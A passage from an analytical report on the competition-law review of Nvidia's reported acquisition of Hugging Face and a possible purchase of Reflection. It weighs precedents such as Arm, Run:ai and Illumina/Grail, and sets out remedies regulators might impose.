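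*輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reported on 29 October that the Justice Department had announced neither a second request nor a challenge. This is weak evidence that the review is going smoothly, because the agencies don't normally announce second requests and the companies may not have disclosed one. EconoTimes reported that the deal was still awaiting clearance in early December. When the companies announced the deal, they allowed until mid-2027 to close it, so they probably expected a long review.

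The questions about Hugging Face run alongside a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Stan reports that the investigation covers Nvidia's investments, how it sells chips and whether it has pressured buyers. It also covers Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on many supercomputers. 鲍 writes that there is no sign that President Trump is directly involved, and that career staff often carry such investigations from one administration to the next.

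The reports name no rival or lawmaker who has complained about the Hugging Face deal, although companies usually make such complaints privately. The press was already covering worries about Hugging Face's neutrality by August, when TechSpot published *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026), a week before Nvidia confirmed the purchase.

By early December there was no public sign of a formal merger review in the European Union, the United Kingdom or China, though each could still open one.

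**European Union.** The European Commission normally reviews deals only when at least two of the companies have large sales in the EU. Hugging Face, with about $150 million of revenue worldwide, is almost certainly too small. But a national authority with the power to review a deal can refer it to the Commission. Germany, for example, can review purchases worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations there, whatever its revenue. France's competition authority is separately investigating Nvidia.

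In the United Kingdom, companies do not have to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a deal, but it can investigate on its own initiative, including for up to four months after a completed deal becomes public. Since 2025 it has been able to review a deal if the buyer has at least a third of the UK supply of some product and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the target has a link to the country. Nvidia's GPU business probably meets the supply and turnover thresholds.

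**China.** Hugging Face has little revenue in China, where users have been unable to reach the site normally since 2023, so the purchase probably falls below the filing thresholds. The Chinese regulator can still review smaller deals if it suspects they would harm competition. It also has leverage over Nvidia because it is investigating whether Nvidia broke the conditions of an earlier purchase.

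### Arm and Run:ai as precedents

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm, a British company, designs processors and licenses the designs to chip makers, which included many of Nvidia's competitors. Its designs are in nearly all smartphones. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken rivals in data-centre networking, driver assistance and cloud processors. Licensees also gave Arm confidential information about their products, and Nvidia might exploit that information or licensees might stop sharing it.

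Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs openly, but the CMA concluded in 2021 that a proposal of this kind would not remove its concerns. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the sale in February 2022, before any court had decided the FTC's case.

Hugging Face resembles Arm more than Reflection does. Like Arm, it is a neutral supplier that Nvidia's rivals depend on, and it holds information about their plans. But model files are easy to move, while a chip maker that has built products around Arm's designs needs years to change. Regulators would therefore have to show that Hugging Face's audience keeps developers there.

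Reflection is in a different position because hardly anyone depends on it, so buying it would give Nvidia no new control over something its rivals need. The fear is that Nvidia would use its existing control over chips to favour Reflection after acquiring it.

Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides GPUs among tasks, is closer to Reflection in this respect. Nvidia agreed to buy it in April 2024 for a reported $700 million. Run:ai's revenue was too low for an ordinary EU filing, but Italy's competition authority referred the case to the European Commission, which cleared it without conditions that December.

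The Commission thought Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre GPUs, but found that it would have neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make them incompatible with competing software. Run:ai had no significant market position, and customers had credible alternatives. The same could be true of Reflection, given the number of other open-weight models. But the decision depended on compatibility, which outsiders can test. It is a poor guide to whether Nvidia would deliver scarce chips late or pass on what it learned from an order. The Justice Department has since looked at the purchase again as part of its wider investigation.

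Illumina's purchase of Grail is a better match than either. Developers of competing cancer tests needed Illumina's sequencing machines, just as most model developers need Nvidia's GPUs, and the FTC argued that Illumina would favour its own test. In December 2023 a US appeals court found enough evidence that the deal was likely to harm competition, but sent the case back because the FTC had applied the wrong standard to Illumina's offer of equal supply terms. Illumina then decided to sell or spin off Grail. However, Grail's rivals had no good alternative to Illumina, while Anthropic already uses chips from Google and Amazon.

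To defend a Hugging Face deal, Nvidia's lawyers will probably cite Microsoft's $7.5 billion purchase of GitHub, the main site for sharing software code. The European Commission cleared it in 2018, reasoning that Microsoft had no incentive to undermine GitHub's openness because developers would leave. Nvidia can make the same argument, but its position in AI chips is stronger than any Microsoft had in software-development tools.

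### Does Nvidia reduce competition or add to it?

The argument for intervention is strongest if regulators consider Nvidia's deals together. The two US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines allow them to examine a series of acquisitions. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, has bought software that allocates them, and would own Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish models. If it also bought Reflection, it would own a developer that competes for the site's users. A bias too small to matter in one of these businesses could matter more if Nvidia repeated it in several.

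The deal would also remove direct competition between Nemotron and Beam. Both are large American models that companies can download, and Nvidia would have less reason to improve both. This overlap would be a weak basis for a lawsuit at present, because neither model has a large share of corporate use and both have other American competitors.

On the other hand, a few closed developers earn most of the money from AI models, and Nvidia could help an open competitor catch up. If Nvidia's money let Reflection release a much better model under the same licence, customers would have more bargaining power with Anthropic and OpenAI, even if they never used the model. Blocking the deal could leave Reflection weaker or lead it to keep its next model closed.

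This is a good argument for funding Reflection but a weaker one for buying it. Nvidia has competed in this market with Nemotron for years, so a purchase would change the ownership of a competitor without adding one. US agencies also discount benefits that companies could achieve without merging, and Nvidia could provide money and chips as a minority investor. To justify a purchase, it would have to show that Reflection could not raise enough money any other way, or that full ownership would produce a better model than cooperation.

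US judges have often been sceptical of cases against a supplier that buys a customer. The Justice Department lost its case against AT&T's purchase of Time Warner in 2018, and the FTC failed to stop Microsoft from buying the games publisher Activision Blizzard in 2023. In both cases the buyer had offered rivals contracts for continued supply. On the evidence so far, a court would probably not block a purchase of Reflection, since Nvidia has little incentive to withhold chips to help a free model. Proof that Nvidia had already traded chip allocations for other purchases would make a block considerably more likely.

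The case against the Hugging Face purchase is somewhat stronger, because many more companies rely on the site and the argument about new competition hardly applies to it. Competition authorities still seem more likely to impose conditions than to block the purchase.

### Conditions that regulators could impose

Regulators have several models for such conditions.

- **Equal supply.** When China cleared Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not to force them to buy the two companies' products together.
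- **Compatibility.** Broadcom, another chip maker, bought the software company VMware in 2023 after promising the European Commission that it would give its competitor Marvell the technical access needed to keep its hardware working with VMware's software for ten years.
- **Separation of information.** Google bought ITA, which supplied flight data to competing travel sites, in 2011. A US court order required it to keep licensing the software and to wall off those competitors' confidential information from its own staff.
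- **Divestiture.** A buyer sells the business that causes the problem. Regulators could ask Nvidia to sell its shares in some of Reflection's competitors, although nobody is known to have proposed this.

For Hugging Face, a regulator could start by making Nvidia's September promises binding. Adding the "equal footing" test that Inside the Suits proposes would be useful. An order could also cover customers' download records and the ranking formula, with an independent monitor to check both.

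Conditions on chip supply would be much harder to enforce. To tell whether Nvidia had delayed an order to help Reflection, a monitor would need to see the whole order queue, know why each customer held its place, and judge within weeks whether a late shipment had an innocent cause. A rule that Reflection must never receive chips before its competitors would be simpler, but it could leave chips idle when the competitors' data centers were not ready.

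Conditions on a deal can also give a government leverage for years. In September 2025, while Chinese and American officials held trade talks in Madrid, China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the Mellanox terms. Nvidia said it complied with the law. The United States had restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, so Nvidia could not supply every product Chinese customers wanted without breaking American rules.
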